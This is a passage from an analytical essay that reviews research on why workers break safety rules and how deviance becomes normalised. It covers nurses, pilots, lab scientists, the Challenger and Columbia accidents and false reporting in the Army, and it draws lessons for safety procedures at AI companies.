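Managers can also make a sound rule seem arbitrary by how they respond to violations. They may praise a worker who finishes on time by taking a shortcut, then discipline the same worker when the shortcut causes an accident, which teaches the worker that punishment depends on luck.

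Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (1998), in *Bending The Rules*, report a larger study, of 182 operators and supervisors on oil and gas installations in the North Sea. Four factors accounted for 64 percent of the differences in how much people broke rules:

- expecting to have to bend the rules to get the work done;
- feeling skilled enough to do without the procedure;
- seeing opportunities for shortcuts;
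- poor planning of the work.

An alternative model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20 percent, and adding it to the four factors raised the total to just 67 percent.

The 64 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Reason defines the first factor as a person's estimate of how likely she is to do something such as break a rule, and asking people whether they expect to break rules is close to asking whether they do. The workers were also already closely supervised and faced credible punishment, so the study can't show what would happen if a company removed those controls.

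Hudson and colleagues also report that workers' opinions of their procedures were a poor guide to whether the procedures had problems. They suggest that people who break a rule every day may stop noticing it, so it no longer affects their opinion, while others judge procedures by remembering when they last broke one. This is evidence against a simple version of claim (a), but not strong evidence. The procedures on these installations were generally good, so few workers may have had a bad rule to complain about, in which case their complaints could explain little.

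The second factor may matter most for engineers. A worker who feels highly skilled can accept that a procedure is sensible for other people and still think it unnecessary for her. Explaining the rule's purpose won't change her mind, since she already agrees with that purpose. Hudson and colleagues warn that training can make the problem worse by increasing workers' confidence in their own skill.

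### Nurses and barcode scanners

Many hospitals require a nurse to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. Software checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and colleagues studied these systems in five American hospitals by watching nurses at work, interviewing staff and analysing the systems' records.

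Researchers studying barcode systems for giving medicines identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* recounts, for example, that nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts or carried several patients' prescanned medicines on one cart. In both cases the record shows a completed scan, but the scan no longer proves that the medicine reached the right patient. Nurses also overrode the system's alerts for about 4 percent of patients and 10 percent of medicines.

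Most of the causes were practical and had little to do with nurses' opinions of the rule. Labels tore or smudged, patients chewed their wristbands, batteries failed, and the wireless signal dropped out. A nurse who believes in scanning may still skip it when the scanner is dead and the patient is in pain. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, also identifies missing or unusable barcodes, inflexible systems and distractions as barriers.

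Faulty equipment could still make safety checks seem arbitrary. Suppose a ward's system produces 100 alerts, 97 from damaged labels and three from real mistakes. A nurse who overrides them all will be right 97 times. She may come to see all alerts as meaningless and ignore the three that matter. This is a narrow form of spillover, from bad alerts to good ones that look identical. On-call engineers at an AI company could develop the same habit if their monitoring software keeps raising false alarms.

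Workarounds also seem to accompany harm. Willem van der Veen and colleagues (2018) reported on 5,793 doses in four Dutch hospitals, watched by observers who disguised what they were looking for. Nurses used at least one workaround for 63 percent of the doses, and the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when they did. But most of the errors were missed doses, and a chaotic medicine round is a more obvious cause of those than bypassing a scanner. The chaos could have led to both the workaround and the error.

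*Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies and found that few had measured the effects of workarounds. It also identified social reasons for using them, including group norms, loyalty to colleagues and a wish to look competent. A new nurse who insists on every scan while patients wait may look slow, even to colleagues who support scanning.

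### Competing rules and the example of colleagues

The pharmacy staff whom Jones and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons for breaking rules. One reason was close to pure perceived arbitrariness. A pharmacist thought some requirements were needlessly detailed, and feared that following them to the letter would make a service look foolish to people in a small rural community.

A dispenser who did not accurately measure the water for a child's antibiotic had no such complaint. The shop was noisy and crowded, the mother was upset, and the dispenser wanted to keep things moving, but would not do it again in hindsight. Another worker copied colleagues, explaining that seeing one person go against a procedure makes it seem all right. A temporary pharmacist had no time to read a whole folder of procedures at a new shop, so asked the staff how they worked and assumed they were following the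 procedures. Someone in that position can break a rule without having any opinion of it, because they have never read it.

Managers sometimes pressed staff to work around the rules. An area manager told a pharmacist not to report that the pharmacy had given a patient the wrong controlled drug, because nobody had been harmed and the report would involve a lot of paperwork. The pharmacist felt uncomfortable but complied. On another occasion, the same pharmacist closed the shop because it was too short-staffed to check medicines properly, and a second pharmacist arrived within two hours. Refusing to work around the shortage had made the company deal with it. When staff quietly skip the check, managers continue to think they have enough people.

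*In Search of Autonomy* (Heldal and Dehlin, 2021) describes an aluminium plant where strict efficiency targets undermined safety rules. Pedestrians and cyclists had to stay inside yellow lines, away from reversing vehicles. But managers updated the targets every day on a board, and walking the long way round counted as waste. Workers regularly crossed the lines to save time, and some cyclists collided with heavy equipment. Managers paid attention to the crossings only after accidents.

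The workers understood what the yellow lines were for, but they had inferred from managers' behaviour that efficiency mattered more. The shop-floor manager admitted that the plant would be much safer if people followed its safety rules as well as they followed its efficiency rules. Engineers at an AI company could likewise put a launch date that executives mention every morning ahead of a safety review, even if no one thought the review was senseless.

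Heldal and Dehlin also interviewed hospital staff, who had more rules than they could follow at once and concentrated on those that managers emphasised. As stress increased, staff recorded fewer of the breaches it caused, because they had no time to fill in the reports. A safety team looking only at the number of recorded breaches would have thought conditions were improving.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018) surveyed 345 Chinese construction workers for *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*. The link between co-workers' violations and a worker's own was 0.63 for routine violations and 0.51 for situational ones, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Routine violations are plausibly easier to copy because a shortcut works every day, while a harness is missing only on some days.

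These figures probably overstate how much workers imitate each other. Each worker described both his own conduct and his colleagues', and someone who cuts corners has a reason to believe that everyone does. Tsang and colleagues found no clear effect of co-workers' norms on builders in Hong Kong. Still, the traffic-light experiments showed that people do copy violations when researchers control what they see, so imitation probably explains some of the link.

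### Pilots who land from unstable approaches

If an airliner is too fast, too high, off course or not properly set up for landing when it reaches a certain height, the approach is unstable and the pilots must "go around", which means climbing away and trying again. In its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation reported that pilots go around after only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Roughly 4 percent of approaches are unstable, so out of 1,000 approaches, pilots should go around about 40 times, but they do so about once.

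This level of non-compliance is remarkable in a profession that takes procedures so seriously, especially since flight recorders can reveal it. The Foundation surveyed more than 2,000 pilots to find out why. Many pilots regarded the criteria for a stable approach as unrealistic, and airline managers often did little about violations. Pilots who had continued to land from an unstable approach were also more tolerant of deviations from the criteria than those who had gone around.

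These answers support claim (a) better than most of the evidence from hospitals, since experts disagreed with the content of a rule and broke it. But breaking the rule may have partly caused their belief that it was too strict. A pilot who has landed safely after 20 unstable approaches has apparent evidence for that belief, and if nearly all her colleagues do the same, she also has their example to follow. Pilots also have practical reasons to avoid a go-around, which burns fuel, delays passengers and may be embarrassing.

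A pilot's experience is a poor guide to whether the rule is sound. The Foundation calculated that going around could have prevented 83 percent of the accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway over a 16-year period. Such accidents are so rare that most pilots will never have one, however often they break the rule. The rule resembles Schauer's good rules that give wrong answers, because nearly every pilot who breaks it will be right that the landing was safe to continue.

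Yet the pilots' objection has some merit, because going around is also risky. The Foundation found that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Criteria that require a go-around for a trivial deviation could therefore replace a small risk with a larger one. Engineers may make a similar argument when a safety rule requires them to interrupt a complicated training run, and their argument deserves to be taken as seriously.

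### Scientists and their safety rules

Laboratory scientists resemble AI researchers more than nurses or shunters do, because they have advanced training and considerable freedom, and often understand the hazards better than their inspectors. Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied such scientists in *Governing the Gap* (2011), using fieldwork at a university that was introducing a system to manage environmental, health and safety rules.

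Huising and Silbey argued that no set of rules can fully match what happens in a laboratory. The most effective staff accepted this. They got to know the scientists, worked out how each requirement could fit a laboratory's routines, and solved problems with help from colleagues elsewhere in the university. Huising and Silbey called this "relational regulation". This is how rules ought to work under Hale and Borys's second view, but it depends on people willing to do a lot of patient, unglamorous work.

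In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, Gokce Basbug, Ayn Cavicchi and Silbey examined safety inspection records from the laboratories of a large university to see whether telling the professor in charge about violations improved compliance. Well-funded, tenured researchers of high status persistently failed to improve. The inspection records can't show whether these professors thought the rules were senseless. They may have been too busy to comply, or have known that nobody would shut down a laboratory that brought in so much money.

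In either case, junior scientists could see that the rules did not bind everyone equally, which is itself a kind of perceived arbitrariness. AI companies compete fiercely for a few star researchers, so they face the same temptation to overlook those researchers' violations for fear of losing them.

*Compliance and initiative* (Costa, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examines a single rule, a double-check, in a Brazilian government unit that makes radioactive drugs for cancer patients. One operator spends 15 to 20 minutes assembling a cassette of tubes, syringes and chemicals that synthesises the drug. A second operator should then check it. The workers had proposed this check themselves, but an internal audit found that they were not doing it. In its own report, the unit attributed this to habit, since technicians assembled the same kit several times a week.

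Costa and colleagues watched the operators and filmed the assembly, then discussed the footage with them. They found two reasons for skipping the check. The second operator was busy preparing the machine that divides the drug into doses, and interrupting him could cause a mistake in that preparation. He also thought the check was unnecessary, because colour-coded caps showed where each part went and the software tested the connections.

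He was partly wrong. The researchers listed 13 features of the assembly and asked how well each kind of check would catch a fault. The software could not check nine of them, including whether the vial holding a vital reagent was properly connected. After the discussion, the second operator recognised the software's limits. He had thought the rule was pointless because of a factual mistake, which a colleague with the right evidence could correct.

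The rule's defenders were also partly wrong. The first operator had developed his own careful checks, feeling the connections tighten and listening for a clip to click. A second person could not repeat some of these checks without taking the cassette apart. In a year and a half, assembly had caused only one failed production run, when somebody left that reagent vial unconnected. It happened on the morning of an audit, and the operators suspected the auditors had distracted them.

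Employees outside laboratories also improvise their own protections. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. Some employees who cared about security felt unable to follow the official policy, so they invented a substitute that fitted their work. The security team usually didn't know about these substitutes. They may be less secure than following the policy, but they are much better than no protection. An audit that counts only compliance would class them as failures.

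### Whether people who break one rule neglect others

None of these studies was designed to test claim (b), but several contain evidence about it. The second operator in the Brazilian unit dismissed the cassette check but insisted that double-checking was essential when entering doses, because the doses changed every day. Workers at the aluminium plant ignored most indicators on the board but watched the temperature of the ovens, which could explode. The employees who practised shadow security rejected a policy but still pursued its purpose. All of them judged each rule separately and kept those whose purpose they could see.

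Pilots ignore the go-around rule almost every time it applies, but they don't seem to have lost respect for other safety rules. If they had, commercial aviation should be far more dangerous than it is.

Audits of airline crews, however, suggest that deliberate violations rarely affect the flight. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records what the crew does, without reporting individuals to their employer. Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who helped develop the method, reported in *On error management* (2000) that more than half of the errors observers recorded were deliberate violations. About 2 percent of those violations had consequences for the flight, compared with 23 percent of unintended procedural slips.

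Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot who became chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, has cited audit data showing that crews who intentionally deviated from procedures made about three times as many errors as crews who did not. Deliberate violations could lead to general carelessness, but it is equally possible that some crews are careless to begin with, or that a difficult flight causes both shortcuts and mistakes. The other errors included unintended ones, whereas claim (b) concerns rules that people choose to neglect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same crews over time and see whether they broke more rules after losing faith in one.

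Even if violations don't spread, they can combine dangerously with other people's mistakes. Hudson and colleagues point out that someone who breaks a rule usually assumes everyone else is following the rules. A technician who skips a test for flammable gas is safe until a colleague drops a hammer and makes a spark. Likewise, an engineer who leaves a sandbox partly open for convenience may be relying on a monitor somebody else has switched off. Claim (c) can therefore be true even when each violation looks harmless and nobody has lost respect for the framework as a whole.

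*Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007), a study of British road maintenance workers, gives the clearest statement of claim (b) from fieldwork. The workers had to limit their exposure to vibrating tools. According to DCHAS (2020), a chemical safety group that used the study in a workshop, the workers estimated their exposure afterwards, in a way that let them finish jobs they would otherwise have had to leave incomplete. Managers ignored this because enforcing the limit would have forced them to reschedule the work. Iszatt-White argued that such a gap between rules and reality can seriously undermine trust in an organisation's rules and reduce compliance.

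That interpretation is plausible, coming from someone who spent time with the workers, and it suggests that spillover is most likely where people falsify records. The workers broke a rule, and they and their managers also maintained a false record together. People who know that one safety record is false have reason to doubt the others. By contrast, the Brazilian operator who openly says that a check is unnecessary gives his colleagues no reason to distrust anything else.

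The Government of Alberta's *When good workers ignore the rules* similarly warns that routine rule-breaking can "metastasize throughout the organization" if colleagues don't correct it. It reports that the workers it studied often broke rules deliberately. Rule-breaking may have been common because it spread among colleagues, but it would also be common if many of the rules were each impractical on their own.

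### Changing rules that people break

When official procedures don't work, people often write their own. Reason cites a survey of about 4,000 people at an English petrochemical plant, in which 56 percent of operators and 51 percent of managers used informal procedures. Workers kept these in private notebooks and passed them on to newcomers. The most direct response is to find out what the notebooks contain and improve the official procedures.

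Mathilde Bourrier's research on maintenance at French and American nuclear plants in the 1990s suggests that workers follow procedures more closely when the procedures can be revised quickly. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers who found a fault in a procedure could get engineers to amend it quickly, and then followed the amended version closely. At a French plant without such a system, workers adapted procedures informally. The plants differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that fast revision caused the better compliance. But it shows that strict compliance is compatible with respect for workers' knowledge if somebody is available to change the rule. An AI company could test whether fast revision improves compliance by promising a decision within a day on any request to amend a safety procedure.

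Operators in the Brazilian unit did the double-check only when they thought it would help: on audit days, after an operator returned from time away, and whenever someone was unsure about the assembly. The new practice had clear reasons and took much less time, but it relied on operators to notice their own doubts, which the most overconfident are least likely to do. Because the unit had recorded only one relevant failure, its staff had little evidence about which checks they could safely drop.

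Hospitals have gone further and removed requirements. In *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff* (2018), Melinda Ashton, a doctor at Hawaii Pacific Health, described a programme in which staff nominated parts of the electronic records system that seemed pointless or badly designed. Managers removed or improved many of them. Deleting one routine entry, in which nurses confirmed their hourly visits to patients, saved about 1,700 hours of nursing time a month across four hospitals.

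This shows that staff can identify burdensome requirements and that managers can act on their suggestions. The hours saved don't measure whether nurses then followed the remaining rules more carefully, as claim (b) and the compliance budget would predict. A company trying something similar should measure compliance with a few unrelated rules before and after, so that it learns whether compliance improved and not only that people like having less paperwork.

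The Flight Safety Foundation recommended that airlines revise their approach criteria, partly because pilots did not regard the existing ones as realistic. One possible objection is that this would reward non-compliance. Pilots who now continue an approach when slightly outside strict limits may also exceed looser ones, making approaches less safe than before. The revision would help only if pilots respected the new limits because they made more sense.

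American speed limits show how serious this objection can be. From 1974, a national limit of 55 miles per hour applied to highways. Drivers routinely exceeded it, but it still slowed them down. Congress repealed it in 1995, and many states raised their limits. Lee Friedman, Donald Hedeker and Elihu Richter (2009) estimated that the higher limits caused about 12,500 additional deaths over the following decade.

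The number of people who break a rule is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it gives. To judge the second sign-off on large training runs, a company would need to know which mistakes reviewers had caught and which ones engineers had fixed beforehand because they knew a review was coming. It could then exempt restarted runs with identical code and data, but have a second engineer review a random sample of them. If the sample contained no serious mistakes over several hundred restarts, the engineers would have been right that restarts didn't need a second sign-off. If it did, the company could restore the requirement and show the engineers the mistakes.

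## Accident investigations and the normalization of deviance

A company would need several hundred restarts, rather than 20, because a short run of safe outcomes is weak evidence about a rare danger. NASA relied on such a run with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Accident investigators can reconstruct years of decisions in far more detail than survey researchers can, but they mostly study decisions that ended badly.

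Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain the Challenger disaster. She found that NASA's engineers had largely followed procedure, and that the procedure had let them accept more and more damage. Many people now use the phrase differently, for workers who get used to breaking safety rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for example, describes the deviations in this case as departures from safety protocols.

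### How the standard moved

Each shuttle took off with two booster rockets built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. In 1977, NASA required shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the shuttle could suffer a failure and still end its mission safely. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected any hot gas to touch the O-rings.

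In a 1977 test, the metal parts of the joint bent apart under pressure instead of closing, which loosened the seal. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. NASA adopted larger O-rings and thicker shims to tighten the joint, but kept the basic design.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
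|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a main O-ring by 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight | Did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as lacking a reliable backup, then waived the fail-safe requirement in March 1983 |
| February 1984 | Two main rings had eroded on one flight | Accepted that later flights might have some erosion |
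| January 1985 | Soot had passed main rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), and heat had reached a backup ring | Accepted the risk |
| April 1985 | A main ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for each of the next six flights |

The 1984 decision rested on Thiokol's estimate that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and on a laboratory test showing that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. That left a margin of about 5 percent, on a part that was never meant to erode. Later tests showed that a ring would seal even with 0.125 inches missing.

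The ring that lost 0.171 inches in 1985 had eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Engineers reasoned that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, and that this one had passed its leak test because the test pressure was too low to reveal the fault. They raised the pressure, but the leak test also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and these holes let in jets of hot gas. As NASA raised the pressure for the nozzle joints in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then 88 percent.

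In Vaughan's account, the same five steps occurred again and again:

1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger.
2. They officially acknowledged it.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

When a shuttle came back safely, the O-ring damage NASA had accepted became the precedent for judging the next case. Nobody had to decide to go in one step from allowing no erosion to allowing an O-ring to fail.

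### Following the rules into disaster

Vaughan (2004) writes in *Theorizing disaster* that she first assumed NASA managers had knowingly broken rules to stay on schedule. In the thirteenth month of her research, she compared three of the most controversial alleged violations with NASA's written procedures and found that the actions in all three cases had complied with them.

For example, a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was a signed record that the review had justified an exception. Members of the Commission took a constraint to be an order not to fly and a waiver to be a decision to ignore that order, so they were angry that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had repeatedly waived the launch constraint. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was also astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineers'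 charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA's procedure required engineers to decide whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped the process. The first is that budget cuts and an ambitious schedule had made compromises between safety, money and time seem normal to engineers as well as managers. One manager told her he spent far more time each day on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints, because a parachute failure would sink an expensive booster, while joint erosion had no serious economic consequences. The second is that information was lost as it moved up the hierarchy, which she calls structural secrecy. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that named cold as a risk factor reached the top-level review as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

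Normalization of deviance works differently from perceived arbitrariness. An engineer who thinks a rule is arbitrary knows what it requires but doubts that she should follow it. NASA's engineers respected their procedures, but those procedures came to allow more and more damage. Explaining the rules better or punishing more violations would have changed little.

The same thing could happen in an AI company where everyone believes in the safety framework. Suppose the company decides no model should complete more than 5 percent of the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities. One model completes 7 percent, and reviewers examine it carefully and conclude that the extra tasks were harmless. The next completes 9 percent, and reviewers note that this is only slightly worse than the last model. The accepted level rises even though the company holds every review and fills out every form honestly. To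 prevent this, the company could require reviewers to justify the whole difference from the original 5 percent, instead of only the latest increase.

### The night before the launch

Perceived arbitrariness did play a part at the end. On 27 January 1986, with 26°F (−3°C) forecast for the next morning's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had helped inspect the boosters from the previous coldest launch, and in *Telecon Meeting* he recalls that the memory of gas blowing past their seals drove him to act. Thiokol had also tested how quickly a compressed O-ring sprang back to follow moving metal. At 75°F the O-ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

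The 53°F limit was somewhat arbitrary. The engineers chose it because nobody had launched at a lower temperature, and they had no calculation showing that a seal would fail at 52°F. Boisjoly admitted during the teleconference that he could not quantify his concern. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He later told the Presidential Commission that he had been asking whether it was "truly logical" that the system had to be at 53 degrees to fly.

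George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation. Lund and Boisjoly both testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready, but that night its engineers had to prove the boosters would fail.

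Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, also opposed the launch. He testified that he could see why NASA questioned the 53°F figure, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature for which the boosters were qualified. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off, so a limit of 50, 45 or 40°F would also have stopped the launch. Showing that a threshold is arbitrary does not show that a particular case would meet every other reasonable threshold.

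Managers declined to adopt the 53-degree limit, which was a good one, partly because they saw no sound reason for the exact number. This was still not an example of claim (a), because the limit never came into force and nobody broke it. Perceived arbitrariness can therefore weaken a safety framework without any violation.

Managers also misread the evidence on temperature. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission also included the undamaged flights. Damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

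### What a run of successes proves

The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited could have happened even if the risk was very high. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would still succeed about 38 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to an engineer who exceeds a limit she thinks is overcautious. Suppose each violation has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster. The chance that 20 violations all pass safely is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent. If she began by thinking the limit was equally likely to be pointless or to guard against this risk, 20 safe violations should raise her confidence that it is pointless from 50 percent to only 55 percent. If the risk were real, it would take about 300 violations to have a 95 percent chance of at least one disaster.

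Perceived arbitrariness and the normalization of deviance can combine. An engineer may break a limit because it looks arbitrary, then take the safe outcomes as proof that she was right, like a pilot who keeps landing safely from unstable approaches. Her colleagues may then start to treat the new level as normal, and the total risk grows with each violation. If each violation independently carries a 1 percent chance of disaster and ten engineers each commit 20, the chance of at least one disaster is about 87 percent.

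Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because officials lowered their standards a little each time they got away with it. Vaughan objects that nobody was gambling, since engineers analysed the damage after each flight and compared it with a numerical standard. This is a fair defence of their honesty, but they also treated each safe return as support for the analysis, even though the flights had caused damage. Feynman argued in an appendix to the Commission's report that the design did not allow for erosion, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong and no basis for inferring safety.

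### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights without causing disaster, and NASA had come to regard foam loss as a maintenance problem. Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that a few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

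The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave organisational causes as much weight as the foam. It criticised NASA for relying on past success instead of sound engineering, such as testing to learn why parts weren't meeting their requirements. The Board also found that engineers worried about the wing had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, much as Thiokol's engineers had to in 1986.

After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office, recorded anomalies more carefully and let engineers take part in every level of flight review. But the safety office never received the direct authority the Commission had recommended, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again. Before the Board published its report, many people at NASA believed the two accidents had nothing in common.

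Rule-breaking played a larger role this time. The Board found that an informal chain of command had operated outside NASA's rules, but it also criticised managers for sticking to an unsuitable protocol after the foam strike. An organisation can evidently follow some rules too rigidly while ignoring others.

Columbia seems to strongly support Vaughan's theory, but the support isn't independent. *NASA Revisited* explains that Vaughan worked for the Board and wrote a chapter of its report.

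### Practical drift over Iraq

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, described a case in which practice drifted from unchanged written rules, whereas at NASA the official standard itself changed. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone in northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, and the crew of a radar plane responsible for controlling the airspace did not intervene.

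The written orders required fighters to search the zone before other aircraft entered it, and required aircraft inside it to use a particular radio frequency and identification code. Over about three years of operations, the helicopter crews had come to enter the zone before the search and to keep using the frequency and code for outside the zone while inside it. The radar controllers had got used to this, but the fighter pilots still expected to find no friendly aircraft there.

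Snook called this process practical drift. Planners write rules for the moments when several groups must coordinate closely. Those moments are rare, so on most days the rules seem excessive, and each group develops habits that suit its own work. The habits are harmless until the groups suddenly depend on each other and each acts as if the others were following the written procedure.

Perceived arbitrariness fits this account better than it fits Challenger. A rule that coordinates several groups will often look pointless to any one of them. An AI team might stop announcing its tests of an unreleased model because nobody responds to the announcements, without knowing that the security team uses them to tell a test from a theft. But not all the drift in Iraq came from impatience with rules. The helicopter crews seem not to have known that they should switch to a different code inside the zone,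 so they could hardly have judged that requirement senseless.

### Reasons people give in health care

John Banja, a medical ethicist, applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (2010). As *Adverse Moral Selection* summarises it, serious departures from standards persist for years until people no longer see them as wrong. People rarely depart from standards out of malice, and typically do so under pressure to perform.

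Banja lists several reasons for these departures. Staff may think the rules are stupid and inefficient, which is almost exactly claim (a). They may not know the rules, or new technology may disrupt their habits. They may also believe they are breaking a rule for the patient's good, or think they can be trusted to work without the rule. Some see colleagues' violations but are afraid to speak up.

Banja uses "normalization of deviance" more broadly than Vaughan does. He includes both people who knowingly break a rule they despise and people who no longer notice they are breaking one. People in the first group may later join the second. For example, a nurse who once skipped a check out of annoyance may, five years later, teach a newcomer the shortened procedure as the correct one. Banja drew on examples and earlier research instead of a survey, so his list of reasons can't show how common each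 one is.

### Criticisms of Vaughan's account

Before publishing her book in 1996, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the engineers and managers she had interviewed. Only Boisjoly objected to its interpretation. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had fought the launch as hard as anyone, and felt that her explanation left no room for individual choice. The others' approval is weak evidence in her favour, since blaming culture and structure is kinder to the people who made the decision. In her later work, Vaughan says that structure strongly influences what people do but doesn't fully determine it. This view fits Boisjoly's conduct better, but it also leaves more room to blame those who gave in.

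A second criticism is that some people did break rules. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that they had not done so. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. Vaughan replies that everyone knew about the damage, and that the organisation's structure hid how serious it was. But the senior officials in charge of the launch did not know about the constraint or its six waivers. Her evidence shows that several notorious "violations" were legitimate, but it does not show that nobody broke an important rule.

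Vaughan may also play down how worried some engineers were. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned in a memo that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was an official NASA category that applied to more than 700 shuttle parts, so managers did not read the memo as a strong warning. However, Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which sounds like more than routine wording. In 1979, Ray, whom Vaughan presents as later helping to fix the design, drafted a memo that called Thiokol's defence of it "completely unacceptable".

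Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, because tests suggested that the backup ring would seal in the first fraction of a second. This supports Vaughan's claim that engineers and managers had accepted the risk together. Her theory seems to explain the years up to 1984 better than the last few months, when several engineers could see the danger and were asking for help.

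### What accident studies leave out

Vaughan worked hard to avoid hindsight. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and reconstructed the decisions in order, to see how each had looked to people who didn't know what would happen next. She argues that the Commission was less careful. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but the Commission took testimony from only the seven who had opposed the launch.

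Researchers chose to study Challenger, Columbia and the Black Hawks because disaster followed, and careful reconstruction can't correct for that selection. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, observes that people always seem to find early warning signs after a major accident. They might find just as many in an organisation that never had an accident. The managers who looked only at flights with damaged O-rings made a similar mistake, because they couldn't see how cold flights differed without knowing how many warm flights had gone well.

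Vaughan's findings suggest that harmless cases were common. Engineers used the same procedure to accept anomalies on many parts of the shuttle, and most of those parts never caused the loss of a shuttle. NASA also sometimes stopped flying to fix a problem, such as a cracked fuel duct. These studies show that normalization of deviance can lead to disaster, which is good evidence that claim (c) is sometimes true. But nobody knows what proportion of accepted anomalies were actually safe, so the studies can't show how often this happens and are poor evidence of how much risk an average departure from a standard adds.

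An AI company could collect the missing numbers. Each time it accepted a result outside a safety limit, it could record the original limit, the reason for the exception and what the reviewers expected to happen. A year later, people who had not approved the exceptions could check a random sample for harm, near misses and wrong predictions. Near misses would be the most useful because there would be far more of them than disasters.

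## Armed forces: impossible requirements, false reports and rules on military AI

A record of safety exceptions is useful only if the people who keep it tell the truth. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study by two retired officers working at the US Army War College, reports that Army officers often certify work that never took place because headquarters demand more than units can do. The study is the closest military evidence for claim (b), because it describes false reports about serious matters as well as trivial ones.

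### More training than days

Wong and Gerras spoke with "scores" of officers and some civilians, including captains at two Army posts, staff at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Officers often insisted at first that they had never sent a false report, but after about 20 minutes they began to mention "fudging" or "checking the box". Surveys rarely give people that long to reconsider, which is a reason to doubt self-reports of obedience like those Tyler and colleagues collected from soldiers in Iraq.

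A 2002 Army War College study found that higher headquarters required a total of 297 days of training from company commanders, who had only 256 days available. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general examined units at 16 locations as they prepared to deploy and found no location where companies could complete all their mandatory tasks.

Commanders could seldom report that they had not met a requirement. One captain recalled that a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, once in each soldier's name. Another, while deployed, had to deliver training on preventing sexual assault, so his unit gathered the platoons around their radios and told them, "Don't touch girls." Officers routinely invented dates for counselling sessions that never happened, checking only that the dates did not fall on weekends.

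Few people believed these reports. Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they didn't trust the compliance data, and one admitted submitting false figures in an earlier job. But the reports let everyone tell the next level up that all was well.

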